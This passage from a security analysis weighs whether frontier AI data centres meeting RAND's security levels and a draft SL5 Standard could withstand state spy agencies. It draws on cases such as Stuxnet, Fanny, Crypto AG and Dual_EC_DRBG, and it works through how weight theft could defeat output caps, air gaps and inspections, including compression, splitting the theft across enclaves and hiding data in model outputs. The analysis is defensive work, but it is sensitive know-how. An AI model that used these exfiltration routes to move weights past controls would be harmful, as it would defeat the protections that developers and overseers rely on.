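These findings show that a signature check can have flaws because it is also code, and that the management controller remains a weak point. None of them shows that an intelligence service has put an implant in an AI cluster. IAPS also concludes that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced states.

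The draft SL5 Standard relies on the accelerator to protect itself, which is a better strategy than trying to perfect every component. This is why the draft covers verification of the rest of the server only briefly, leaving it to government frameworks and company policy. But the strategy needs chips that aren't yet on the market.

The SL5 Standard's defence against firmware implants would stop attackers from stealing weights if accelerators could protect them even from a compromised server, and if the attackers couldn't reach the chipmakers' keys and factories. On the hardware companies can buy now, an implant in the server could still undermine the accelerator's protection, so the same design assumes a weaker adversary. Even with better chips, sabotage would be harder to prevent than theft, because a compromised server could still interrupt the work without being able to read the weights.

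## Crossing air gaps

An air gap is supposed to stop a spy from sending orders to an implant or getting data back from it, which would limit the implant's use. The NSA and the CIA have worked on crossing air gaps since at least 2008. Sabotage only requires getting in, while exploring a network also requires sending commands. Stealing model weights requires getting a very large file out, and none of the public cases involved a transfer of that kind.

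### What the public cases achieved

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Kaspersky says it infected more than 200,000 computers, damaged about 1,000 machines and reportedly ruined almost a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. CIO's *Fanny superworm likely precursor Stuxnet* notes that its attribution to the NSA and Israel comes from news articles and books that cite unnamed US government sources.

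Accounts differ on how Stuxnet got in. RAND cites one press report that a mechanic plugged in a USB device, and another that the worm came through hacked suppliers. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* reports that one early infection came within hours of the attackers preparing that copy of the worm, which Kaspersky thought was too fast for delivery by USB stick. All three accounts could be true, because the worm had several early victims.

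Fanny, a worm that the Equation Group created in 2008, comes closer to what someone stealing weights would need. Kaspersky concluded that its main purpose was to map air-gapped networks and run commands on them. Securelist's *A Fanny Equation* says that infected USB drives carried the operators' requests in and the answers out. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* lists targets in the Middle East and Asia, and says that Fanny used two zero-days that researchers later found in Stuxnet. This suggests that the two worms' developers worked together or shared tools.

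The CIA had a similar project called Brutal Kangaroo. WikiLeaks published 11 documents about it in 2017 as part of Vault 7. They date from August 2012 to February 2016, according to SC Magazine's *WikiLeaks CIA's Brutal Kangaroo toolset lets malware hop onto closed networks*. The tools could link infected machines inside a closed network into a covert network of their own. The technology site Motherboard reported that data returned to the CIA when somebody plugged a USB drive from the closed network back into a connected computer. The operation therefore depended on an unwitting employee, as Quartz's *Wikileaks* pointed out. The documents show what the CIA built, but the trade publication SecurityWeek said only that the agency had "allegedly used" it.

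In January 2014 the New York Times reported that the NSA could reach some offline computers by radio. Someone first had to put a small transmitter in or on the machine, sometimes before the buyer received it. The device could then exchange data with a receiver several miles away. The newspaper relied on NSA documents, computer experts and officials, and dated the technology to 2008 or earlier. The newspaper's widely repeated figure of nearly 100,000 computers covers all the NSA's software implants, most of which arrived over ordinary networks.

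| Case | Getting in | Sending commands | Getting data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Achieved | Not needed, because the worm could act alone | Not needed for sabotage |
| Fanny, 2008 | Achieved | By USB drive | By USB drive |
| Brutal Kangaroo, 2012–2016 | Designed for it | Designed for it | Designed for it, by USB drive |
| NSA radio implants, from 2008 | Needed physical access | By radio | By radio |

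These accounts are good evidence that a leading agency can get into an isolated network and communicate with it, but much weaker evidence that it can get a terabyte of data out, since none describes a theft of that size. A map of a network or a set of documents takes up far less space than a frontier model.

### How often isolation fails

Attackers other than US agencies have also crossed air gaps. RAND cites a 2021 report by the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. ESET suspected state involvement in all of them. Almost half could receive commands as well as send data out. Many had operated for years before anyone detected them, so the count is a minimum.

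Isolated networks can also connect to the internet by accident, without an attacker. Many of the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests to see whether anything inside can contact the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. This is one person's estimate, and RAND doesn't make clear whether it applies to each network or to all of them together. Still, it suggests that organisations with decades of experience struggle to keep a network isolated, and an implant already inside could use such a lapse.

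RAND includes the same kind of test at SL4, and it carries over to SL5. Software inside the protected area continually tries to reach the internet, so that the company finds an accidental connection before an intruder uses it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also calls for exfiltration tests, but lets the company decide how often to run them. If accidental connections are anywhere near as common as the expert thought, testing once a year would be far too infrequent.

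### Keeping an attacker out

SL5's physical measures address the methods in the leaks. Fanny and Brutal Kangaroo needed a working USB port, and SL5 leaves none on the isolated network. SL5 also excludes built-in radio hardware, so an attacker has to supply the transmitter, and the bans on personal devices and on working alone make it harder to bring one in.

RAND also anticipates that an attacker might break something important and wait for a hurried engineer to connect an outside device to fix it. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the system running, so staff may not connect such a device even during a serious failure. This is a good rule, though staff would be under great pressure to break it if a failure stopped an expensive training run.

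Weekly inspection is the main defence against a hidden radio implant, but it becomes very difficult in a large data centre. A company with tens of thousands of servers would probably have to inspect a sample instead of every device. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on checking compliance with future AI treaties, gives the standard formula for the chance of finding at least one altered device:

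P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of devices that have been altered and n is the number inspected. If 1 per cent of servers contain an implant, inspecting 100 gives a 63 per cent chance of finding one. But a spy may need only one implanted server. If there is one among 10,000, inspecting 100 gives a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting a fresh random sample of 100 every week for a year raises the chance to only about 41 per cent.

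The formula also assumes that inspectors always notice when a device they examine has been altered. MIRI's paper leaves open whether even taking hardware apart would reveal the best-hidden implants. X-rays can help by showing how a part differs from a known-good one, if the company has one it can trust.

The larger problem is that an AI developer has to keep bringing in new training data, software, replacement hardware, and engineers who know how to repair the hardware. RAND's rules on moving information across the SL5 air gap mostly concern what leaves. The SL5 Standard does more to control what enters, but screening outside data remains one of its unsolved problems.

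As a barrier to entry, the SL5 air gap is therefore designed for an attacker below Five Eyes grade. It would probably stop the USB methods that Fanny and Brutal Kangaroo used, but it is much less likely to stop every supplier, technician and data file that an agency could use over several years. RAND's experts gave OC5 a 60 to 80 per cent chance of reaching an air-gapped network at an otherwise ordinary company. SL5 should lower that chance, but nobody has published an estimate of by how much. The frameworks don't rely on the air gap alone and also limit what an intruder could take out.

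### Emissions and small secrets

Side channels, such as a computer's radio emissions, sound and power use, offer another way across an air gap. Intelligence agencies have long studied them. RAND traces US awareness of the problem to the Second World War, four decades before the first unclassified paper on it appeared in 1985. In one case, the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

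The size of model weights would not be enough on its own to prevent theft across an air gap if the attacker already controls software on the machine and can make it transmit deliberately. RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to steal a whole model through side channels, because the channels are slow and weights are large. But MIRI cites a laboratory experiment in which ordinary computer hardware sent 300,000 bits a second by radio over a very short distance. At that rate, a terabyte would take about ten months to send. The attacker would need a receiver close by for all that time, so guards and inspections would help.

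Shielding reduces the rate. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result in communications theory, gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. A defender can lower S by shielding and raise N by jamming. MIRI calculates that limiting a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 62 decibels weaker than the noise, or more than a million times weaker.

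The SL5 Standard's requirement of 100 decibels of shielding for weight enclave racks is therefore a serious measure. Some enclosures designed to meet the NSA specification behind the requirement have reached that figure in tests. Reaching it would be harder with AI racks, which need large openings for air, power and cables. Whether 100 decibels is enough also depends on how strong the signal is when it reaches the shield.

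The NSA wrote the specification, but a company defending against the NSA doesn't need to take the agency's word for how much an enclosure weakens a signal, because it can measure this itself. The remaining danger is that the agency knows of a kind of emission that the public tests don't cover. The shielding plausibly prevents a whole model from leaking, provided that it works with real AI racks and the company tests it regularly.

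Shielding offers much less assurance for a small secret. If a shielded room leaked only one bit a second, a typical 256-bit encryption key could leak in less than five minutes, while a terabyte would take about 250,000 years. RAND cites researchers who used equipment that cost $3,000 to extract keys from outside a room.

The output cap would not stop someone from getting the model by stealing one of the encrypted disks that the SL5 Standard exempts from the cap, along with the disk's key. Both frameworks try to prevent this by keeping important keys inside protected hardware, but the disks still need guarding almost as carefully as the enclave.

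### What the output caps allow

RAND gives different figures for its output caps at different levels, partly because they apply to different things.

At SL3, RAND suggests limiting a server that holds the weights to returning 400 kilobytes an hour to people who can run any code on them. RAND describes this as about 100 bits a second, but it is nearly 900, so RAND may have meant bytes. As an alternative, RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts.

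Each year, the total data leaving the protected area over a continuous connection must not exceed a small share of the weights' size under SL4. RAND suggests 5 per cent, but says that choosing a more accurate threshold needs further research.

SL5's limit of 50 gigabytes a month covers every way out of the isolated network, including physical media. RAND expects transfers on physical media to be rare and wants the media to hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Optical discs might be suitable.

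These limits would allow the following amounts to leave if an attacker used the whole allowance to steal a one-terabyte model:

| Limit | Amount per year | Time to remove 1 TB | Time if 100 GB is enough | Time if 10 GB is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, one server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years | 2.9 years |
| SL3, 50 researchers at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months | Less than a month |
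| SL4, 5 per cent a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| SL5, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months | Less than a month |

Surprisingly, SL5 allows twelve times as much data out as SL4. Its monthly allowance is looser for any model smaller than 12 terabytes, the size at which 5 per cent equals 600 gigabytes. But SL5 also includes all of SL4's controls, so continuous connections should still obey the lower cap. Any data beyond that cap could leave only in separate transfers that people have approved, so an intruder could not simply leave a program running until it had used the whole allowance.

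That makes the reviewers very important. They would have to recognise stolen weights among legitimate research results, and an attacker could disguise or encrypt the data. RAND doesn't explain how reviewers should check a large file they cannot read in full. A strict rule would reject anything whose contents they don't understand, but this would frustrate researchers.

### Why the file size is misleading

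The columns for 100 and 10 gigabytes matter because a thief may not need the complete file. A less precise copy of a model often works nearly as well, and part of a model might still be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the stored size, and preferably even less.

A tenfold reduction would cut the 20 years that SL4 seems to provide to two years, well within the time an OC5 attacker can spend. It would cut SL5's 20 months to two months. Extracting the weights through the SL3 server would still take about 29 years, but an attacker who used the 50 researchers' combined allowances would need less time.

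Newer research suggests that a factor of ten underestimates how far a thief could compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to use some computing power to restore a model could shrink its weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability. Most of the tests used small models, so the upper figure is less certain for frontier models, though there were signs that larger models are easier to compress. At a hundredfold reduction, a one-terabyte model would fit on one of RAND's 10-gigabyte discs.

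A smaller copy also gives the company less time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume the same chance of detection, p, each day, so a theft that takes T days has a (1 − p)ᵀ chance of going unnoticed. If p is, for illustration, 1 per cent, a theft that takes 20 months has about a 0.2 per cent chance of going unnoticed. A copy a tenth the size would take two months, which raises the chance to 54 per cent.

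A company can restore the margin by calculating its cap from the smallest useful copy. If that copy is 100 gigabytes, a cap of 5 per cent a year would allow 5 gigabytes rather than 50, and the theft would again take 20 years. SL5's cap is fixed at 50 gigabytes a month, so a company would have to choose a much lower figure.

The number of copies also matters, because RAND permits several protected areas, each with its own copy of the weights, and describes the SL4 cap as a limit on each area. An attacker who controlled 20 areas could take a different part of the model from each and finish in one year instead of 20 years. The SL5 Standard also allows several enclaves and sets limits at each enclave's boundary. A company would be safer with a single limit on the total across all of them.

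### The dispute among RAND's experts

RAND's experts disagreed about output caps, which opponents called both ineffective and harmful to ordinary work. The size of the allowance bears on that dispute. RAND doesn't give either side's calculations, but the published limits suggest that who is right depends heavily on what the system is for.

SL4's cap would be tight for a commercial service even if users needed only short text answers. For a one-terabyte model, it permits about 137 megabytes a day. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. The cap would therefore support only about 4,500 such users for each protected area, or somewhat more if the company compressed the text. Images, speech and video would use up the allowance far sooner.

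A thief can also hide stolen data in customer traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a model's answers contain hidden information. In the paper's example, the check would lengthen a theft from two days to more than a year. The paper stresses that the method detects hidden information but doesn't prevent theft, so it can support a cap but not replace one.

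Many popular research tools for debugging a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights. The SL5 Standard proposes putting those tools inside the enclave, where their internal traffic doesn't count towards the cap. A powerful model could also send out only a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave could carry out. These measures make a low cap more practical for a company that uses its best model internally, but they do little for a company whose business depends on millions of customers.

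The opponents are therefore probably right that a strict cap would be very hard to combine with a large commercial service. They are less convincing about internal research, where the company can decide what needs to leave. They are also right that a carelessly chosen cap doesn't work, but no public evidence shows that an attacker could get a large model past a sufficiently low cap properly enforced by hardware.

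### Whether a small leak is acceptable

MIRI's study makes the best case for accepting a small leak. It argues that trying to stop every signal is expensive and unnecessary, because a few thousand bits a second are of little use for moving a large model. At 5,000 bits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to copy out. A one-terabyte model would take about 50 years.

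By one estimate, the equipment needed to reach such a low rate would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the computers it protects, not counting guards and inspections. If so, almost any frontier developer could afford strong protection against emissions. But the estimate comes from a three-week research project, and nobody has built and tested the complete design.

The study also deals with a country that has signed an AI treaty and wants to cheat without inspectors noticing, rather than a spy stealing from a company. The country loses if inspectors catch it once, but a spy who steals a model has succeeded even if the company finds out the next day. A leak that is too slow for cheating on a treaty could also be more than fast enough for stealing keys or research secrets.

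Compression also weakens the argument. At 5,000 bits a second, the one-terabyte model would take about five years to leak if compressed tenfold, and about six months if compressed a hundredfold. The company can accept a small leak of bulk weights only if it chooses the rate with compression in mind, and it shouldn't accept any leak of the keys.

The SL5 defences hold against the bulk removal of weights if the company bases its cap on the smallest useful copy, applies the cap to all enclaves together and strictly controls every disk that leaves. An attacker would then need far more than the abilities shown in the leaks, and recruiting one employee would not be enough. RAND's allowance of 50 gigabytes a month doesn't meet these conditions for a one-terabyte model. The SL5 Standard could meet them, but only if the company sets a low enough cap.

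## Equipment altered before delivery and weakened cryptography

An air gap and an output cap protect a system after a company has built it. US and British agencies have also interfered with equipment, keys and encryption methods before these reached the user. The buyer then installs the compromised product and trusts it. Four cases are public, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

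### Routers opened on the way to the customer

In May 2014 Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received Snowden's archive, published a page from a June 2010 NSA newsletter. In it, the head of the agency's Access and Target Development department explained how staff intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices, put "beacon" implants in them, resealed them and sent them on, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014). A photograph showed people opening a box with Cisco's logo on it.

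The NSA newsletter item *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets* calls interdictions "some of the most productive operations in TAO" because they put access points inside networks that were otherwise hard to enter. In one case it describes, an implanted beacon contacted the NSA's covert servers after several months, and the agency used it to get further into the device and survey the surrounding network.

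This is good evidence that the NSA intercepted equipment and that the interception worked at least once. Greenwald went further, writing that the agency "routinely" received or intercepted devices exported from the United States. Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014) repeated his claim. He may be right, but nobody has published a count, and the newsletter's author had reason to emphasize successes.

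Cisco didn't confirm the interceptions, but denied having any part in them. Its general counsel, Mark Chandler, wrote that the company did not help any government weaken its products. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* reported that Cisco also complained to the US president. Cisco's technical assessment, *Customer Recommendations*, concluded that the newsletter contained nothing about specific products or implant techniques and revealed no new vulnerabilities. The assessment was accurate but offered customers little reassurance, because a manufacturer cannot patch something that a third party adds after the product leaves the factory.

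### A cipher company owned by two intelligence services

The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970, according to a February 2020 report by the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF. The report's main evidence was an internal CIA history. More than 120 countries bought the company's machines, and the owners made sure they could read many of the customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

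An agency's history of its own success deserves some caution, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main points later in 2020 and found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. Crypto AG had denied such allegations for years, including after Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992. Most of its staff apparently believed the denials, because only a few people at the company knew who owned it.

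### Keys taken from a SIM card maker

Each SIM card holds a secret key used to encrypt the link between a phone and the network. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, citing 2010 GCHQ documents from Snowden's archive, that a joint British and American team had broken into the internal network of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stolen these keys in bulk. An agency with the keys could decrypt calls it had intercepted by radio without the phone company's help.

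Gemalto responded within a week. It had detected two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 and 2011, and thought that an NSA and GCHQ operation had "probably happened". But it said that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, and that stolen keys would have worked only against older, second-generation mobile networks. A week is very little time to rule out such a theft by two of the world's best intelligence services five years earlier. The attackers' documents and Gemalto's own findings support the claim that a break-in occurred, but the amount taken remains in dispute.

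### A random number generator and Juniper's firewalls

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2006 NIST, which sets US cryptographic standards, approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG that the NSA had championed. A year later two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever had chosen the generator's built-in constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output, though they didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

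In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos in Snowden's archive appeared to confirm a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later withdrew it. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied ever agreeing to deliberately weaken a product.

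RAND writes only that reports "allege" a back door, while *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states it as fact. The evidence is closer to Cook's version, because the design allows a back door, the NSA never showed how it picked the constants, and the leaked documents describe efforts to influence standards. The case is very strong but incomplete, because nobody outside the agency has produced the secret itself.

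Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in some of its firewalls, and considered this safe because it had added its own precautions. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Outside researchers showed that Juniper's main precaution had never worked, and that in 2012 somebody had altered the generator in a way that would let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper has not publicly named the intruder. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the company had adopted the generator to satisfy the US Defense Department, and that people involved in the investigation blamed Chinese hackers for the change.

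### The elliptic curves were probably never rigged

RAND's examples of deliberate back doors include a suspicion, which now looks wrong, about the elliptic curves that NIST published as a standard in 2000. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects used in many digital signatures and secure connections. RAND notes that a rival curve became popular because people worried that the NSA had chosen values in the NIST curves that let it break the encryption.

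The worry was about the "seeds", the starting numbers used to generate the curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes how the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. A scrambling function turns each seed into part of a curve's definition, so nobody could choose a curve directly. But someone who knew of a secret weakness could have tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve.

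In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock on various days between May 1997 and April 1998. Until then, the favourite theory was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a pay rise, then forgotten the wording. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

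This matters because it shows how little choice the NSA had. Suppose the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed:

63 million seconds × 16 curves ≈ 1 billion options ≈ 2³⁰

The most serious published scenario for rigging the curves, by cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, relied on 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out their method completely.

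The NSA published only about half of the valid seeds that the procedure produces, and nobody knows why it skipped the others. The factor of 16 generously allows for this. A back door would now require a weakness common enough to turn up within a billion tries but obscure enough to have escaped 25 years of public research. That makes a back door much less plausible than it seemed when RAND was writing in 2024, and companies have no good reason to avoid the curves for fear of one.

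As Cook argues, the suspicion was still reasonable at the time because of what the NSA had apparently done with Dual_EC_DRBG. But Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that this kind of doubt erodes trust in the systems that protect the internet. (The Anthropic team donated the $36,864 prize for the answer to Robinson's organisation, ISRG.) The NSA could have prevented a quarter of a century of speculation by recording how it made the seeds.

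According to RAND, the NSA also secretly strengthened the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s using its knowledge of an attack technique unknown to the public, while allegedly favouring a short key that it could break by trying every possibility. A buyer who sees only the finished standard cannot easily tell whether the agency strengthened or weakened it.

### What the frameworks ask of suppliers

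The frameworks contain many measures against bad suppliers and altered equipment. Some would reveal tampering no matter who did it. Others require the company to accept another organisation's judgement, which is only as good as that organisation's knowledge and honesty.

| Measure | Where it appears | Could it expose tampering by anyone? | Whom the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a supplier's reputation and security | RAND, SL3 | No | The reviewers and the supplier's public record |
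| Short list of trusted makers | RAND, SL5 | No | The agencies that write the list |
| Supplier inventory, and security terms for subcontractors | SL5 Standard | No | The suppliers' own answers |
| Screening of a supplier's developers | SL5 Standard | No | Whoever does the vetting |
| Certified encryption devices | SL5 Standard | No | The test laboratory and the standard's designers |
| Tamper detection built into accelerators | SL5 Standard | Partly, once the chip has left the factory | The chipmaker |
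| Physical inspection and electrical tests | RAND, SL5; SL5 Standard | Yes, given a reliable device to compare with | Whoever supplied that device |

At SL3, RAND wants all work devices to come from "reputable and independent" providers, and advises companies to avoid any accused of espionage. Suppliers whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the company's own security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds continuous assessment of every supplier and extends the checks to the suppliers' suppliers, down to the fourth and fifth tier.

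These rules would have helped most with Gemalto, an honest company that was hacked. They do nothing about interdiction, because the NSA would still have opened Cisco's equipment in transit even if Cisco had passed every review.

Crypto AG would probably have passed a supplier review during its first two decades under secret ownership. It was a respected firm in a neutral country, and few outsiders had reason to doubt it. A buyer who refused to deal with any company whose owners it couldn't identify might have avoided it, since the CIA and its partner hid their ownership behind a legal structure in Liechtenstein. The general NIST guidance quoted in the SL5 Standard mentions reviewing ownership, but an intelligence service can defeat such a review by recruiting a real person to pose as the owner.

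RAND's rule about allegations would have excluded Crypto AG after the arrest in Iran, too late to protect customers who had bought its machines more than twenty years earlier. Applied strictly, the rule would also let an intelligence service remove an honest supplier from the market just by starting a rumour.

The Gemalto case points to a gap in the SL5 Standard. The draft suggests that the maker embed a secret identity key in each accelerator during manufacturing, but doesn't forbid the maker from keeping a copy. If a chipmaker kept copies, a break-in there could undermine attestation for all of its customers. If each chip instead generated its own key and never released it, the chipmaker would have no keys to steal.

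### Lists of trusted makers

At SL5, RAND goes beyond vetting and would have the national security community draw up a short list of trusted manufacturers. This makes sense because other intelligence services are the most likely to know if a foreign service has taken over a factory, and an AI company has no way of finding out for itself.

The supplier list works only if the people who write it don't want the weights themselves and would warn the company about a compromised supplier even when they benefited from the compromise. In the 1980s the CIA knew better than almost anyone how reliable Crypto AG was, but it benefited from the compromise and was very unlikely to warn customers.

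*SL5 Standard for AI Security* makes the same assumption in several places. It suggests that the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government obtains chips from approved factories, could supply some components if the government cooperated. It also says that NSA-certified encryption devices may be preferable to commercial ones for links between sites, and leaves open whether commercial ones are good enough. These suggestions are reasonable for a US company worried about China, but strange for one trying to protect itself against the NSA.

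IAPS recommends that governments map which parts of AI data centres come from China and move those supply chains to more trusted places. It says an attacker could alter equipment such as cables, cooling and power systems before installation, and acknowledges that products made outside China may also be at risk. Moving production would hinder Chinese intelligence, but the routers in the NSA's newsletter were exported from the United States.

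A company could avoid the problem by making its own equipment, which both frameworks encourage for critical parts. Some of the largest AI companies design their own accelerators, but they still depend on one of the few outside factories in the world that can make them. Making equipment in-house is more realistic for small, simple devices, such as the hardware that enforces the output cap. A competent team could design those using common parts bought without revealing their purpose.

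The defences against covertly controlled suppliers work against a foreign service if the company's own government knows about the problem and tells the truth. They assume an adversary weaker than a Five Eyes agency, which could control a supplier and also help write the list that recommends it.

### Checking hundreds of thousands of devices

Unlike secret ownership, interdiction leaves physical traces that a careful buyer can look for. The SL5 Standard requires accelerators to detect tampering and suggests that they erase their secrets if they detect it, but leaves the details to the company.

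The journey from factory to data centre gets little attention. NIST's general text includes delivery among the stages at which anti-tamper measures should apply, but the draft's added guidance for chipmakers mentions only design, manufacturing and integration. RAND's benchmark has no specific rule about transport either. A company could send its own guards to collect the most sensitive equipment. In 2015, Cisco said it would ship products to vacant addresses for some especially sensitive customers, so that an agency couldn't tell who the buyer was. That might work for a few routers, but probably not for a frontier training cluster, because everyone in the industry would know who had ordered that many chips.

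The draft's acceptance tests cover only a sample of accelerators, so they could easily miss a single altered one. Checking all of them may be practical. If a cluster has 200,000 accelerators and each inspection takes 15 minutes, the job takes 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 people working for a year. This is a small expense for a company that has just spent billions of dollars on the chips. Servers, cables, power supplies and the steady flow of replacement parts would add a good deal more work, but the number of devices isn't the main obstacle.

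Finding a known-good device to compare with the delivered ones is harder, because one from the same shipment might have the same implant. The company could buy reference units separately, at different times and through different buyers, and compare findings with other customers, since an agency that tampers with one customer's order can't easily tamper with everyone else's. Neither framework requires this check, which the company could do without trusting the government and with very little trust in the manufacturer. It would fail if the factory had altered every unit, or if the change was inside a chip and too small to see.

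Isolation also makes interdiction less useful than it was in 2010. The beacon in the NSA document was useful because it could contact the agency over a network. Inside an SL5 facility it would have no such connection, so it would need a hidden radio that could get through the shielding, or some other way across the air gap. The devices that connect to the outside world, mainly the encryptors on the links between sites, are few enough that a company could take apart one or two from every batch and closely examine all the rest.

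The defences against interdiction therefore work only if the company checks every device that matters to the security of the weights against a reference from a source the attacker hasn't touched. The draft allows the company to check only a sample of accelerators, so a single altered unit would probably get through.

### When a second supplier helps

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for diverse suppliers "where feasible", and for other precautions where there are too few to choose from. Whether a second supplier improves security depends on how the company uses that supplier.

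Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of compromising any one supplier, and that the suppliers are independent. If data has to pass through two products in a row, such as the draft's paired encryptors, the attacker needs to compromise both:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

If the company instead divides its work between two makes of accelerator, each of which decrypts the weights, compromising either one is enough:

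1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 per cent

A second make of accelerator nearly doubles the risk of theft, but it protects against shortages and against sabotage that would stop every chip of one make at the same time. The draft partly reflects this, since one of its controls recommends multiple suppliers for availability. A company that mainly fears theft would be better off with one make that it has examined thoroughly.

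The suppliers also have to be independent. Competing accelerators may be made in the same factory. Competing encryptors may share a component or follow the same cryptographic standard, and if that standard is weak, both fail.

### Certification would not have caught a weak standard

The SL5 Standard relies on the US government's FIPS validation for the encryptors between sites. Validation catches many careless mistakes by checking that a product implements approved methods correctly, but it doesn't check whether the methods themselves contain back doors. Dual_EC_DRBG was an approved method for several years, so a product could have used it and still passed.

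Public scrutiny has a better record than secrecy at exposing weakened cryptography. RAND cites TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use around the world. Its export version had a back door that cut the effective key to 32 bits, few enough for a computer to try every key. The flaw existed from 1995 but became public only in 2023, and the algorithm was secret for most of that time. By contrast, NIST had published the design of Dual_EC_DRBG, and outsiders saw the danger within about a year.

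RSA and Juniper were still shipping products with the generator in 2013, six years after the warning. To prevent this, someone at each company would have had to read the research and refuse to use an algorithm that the government had approved.

AI may speed up public scrutiny of cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, before any production system depended on it. AI might also make deliberately planted weaknesses easier to find. Intelligence services can use the same tools but have less reason to publish what they find.

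The cryptographic methods a company would choose today are probably sound. Dual_EC_DRBG has been withdrawn, and the evidence now suggests that the elliptic curves are safe. But the frameworks would not protect a company from the next weakened standard, because they treat government approval as proof of quality. Here they assume a weaker adversary, with no influence over the standards body. A company could improve on them fairly cheaply by employing its own cryptographers, insisting on published reasons for every constant, and encrypting its most important data twice with methods from unrelated designers.

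## Mass exploitation, intercepted links and stocks of unknown flaws

Opening a router in transit takes staff, time and a known buyer. US and British agencies also built permanent systems for breaking into computers and copying internet traffic, and they collected unknown software flaws to use when needed. An agency with such systems can add an AI developer to its targets with little extra work. RAND proposes putting several independent layers of defence between the attacker and the weights, which works only if they really are independent.

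### TURBINE and the growth of the NSA's implants

The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect 'Millions' of Computers with Malware* (March 2014), based on Snowden's documents, reports that the NSA was managing only 100 to 150 implants in 2004. (The digital rights group EFF says "a few hundred".) Over the next six to eight years the number grew to tens of thousands, and earlier press reports put it at 85,000 to 100,000. That was too many for people to manage individually. In a 2009 presentation, the agency described scale as one of its greatest challenges and said its human operators limited how far it could scale.

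The NSA's solution was TURBINE, which automated much of the work of controlling implants and collecting data from them. It was running in some form by July 2010. No published document shows that it controlled anywhere near the millions of implants it was designed for.

Automation seems to have been cheap. The NSA requested $67.6 million for 2013 for "Owning the Net", a programme that included TURBINE. Even if all of that had been spent on managing 85,000 implants, it would have been about $800 each. The GENIE programme averaged about $9,500 per implanted machine, so most of the money presumably went on breaking into machines and using the results.

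Critics objected to TURBINE mainly as mass surveillance. In The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA mimics criminals in bid to infect millions of computers, report says*, Michael Sutton of the security company Zscaler called it "a federally funded botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). The NSA replied that it kept its foreign intelligence operations "as tailored as possible". That dispute matters less to AI developers than it did to the public, because a company with a frontier model would be a plausible target even under a narrow policy.

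Some of the people the agencies hacked had no intelligence value of their own. One NSA employee wrote about targeting the administrators of foreign phone and internet companies to reach the people who used their networks. GCHQ hacked engineers at Belgacom, a Belgian phone company, and had secret access to its systems from at least 2010. An AI developer therefore has to worry about the staff of its network providers and contractors, whom it can't vet as thoroughly as its own staff.

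### QUANTUM and the internet's backbone

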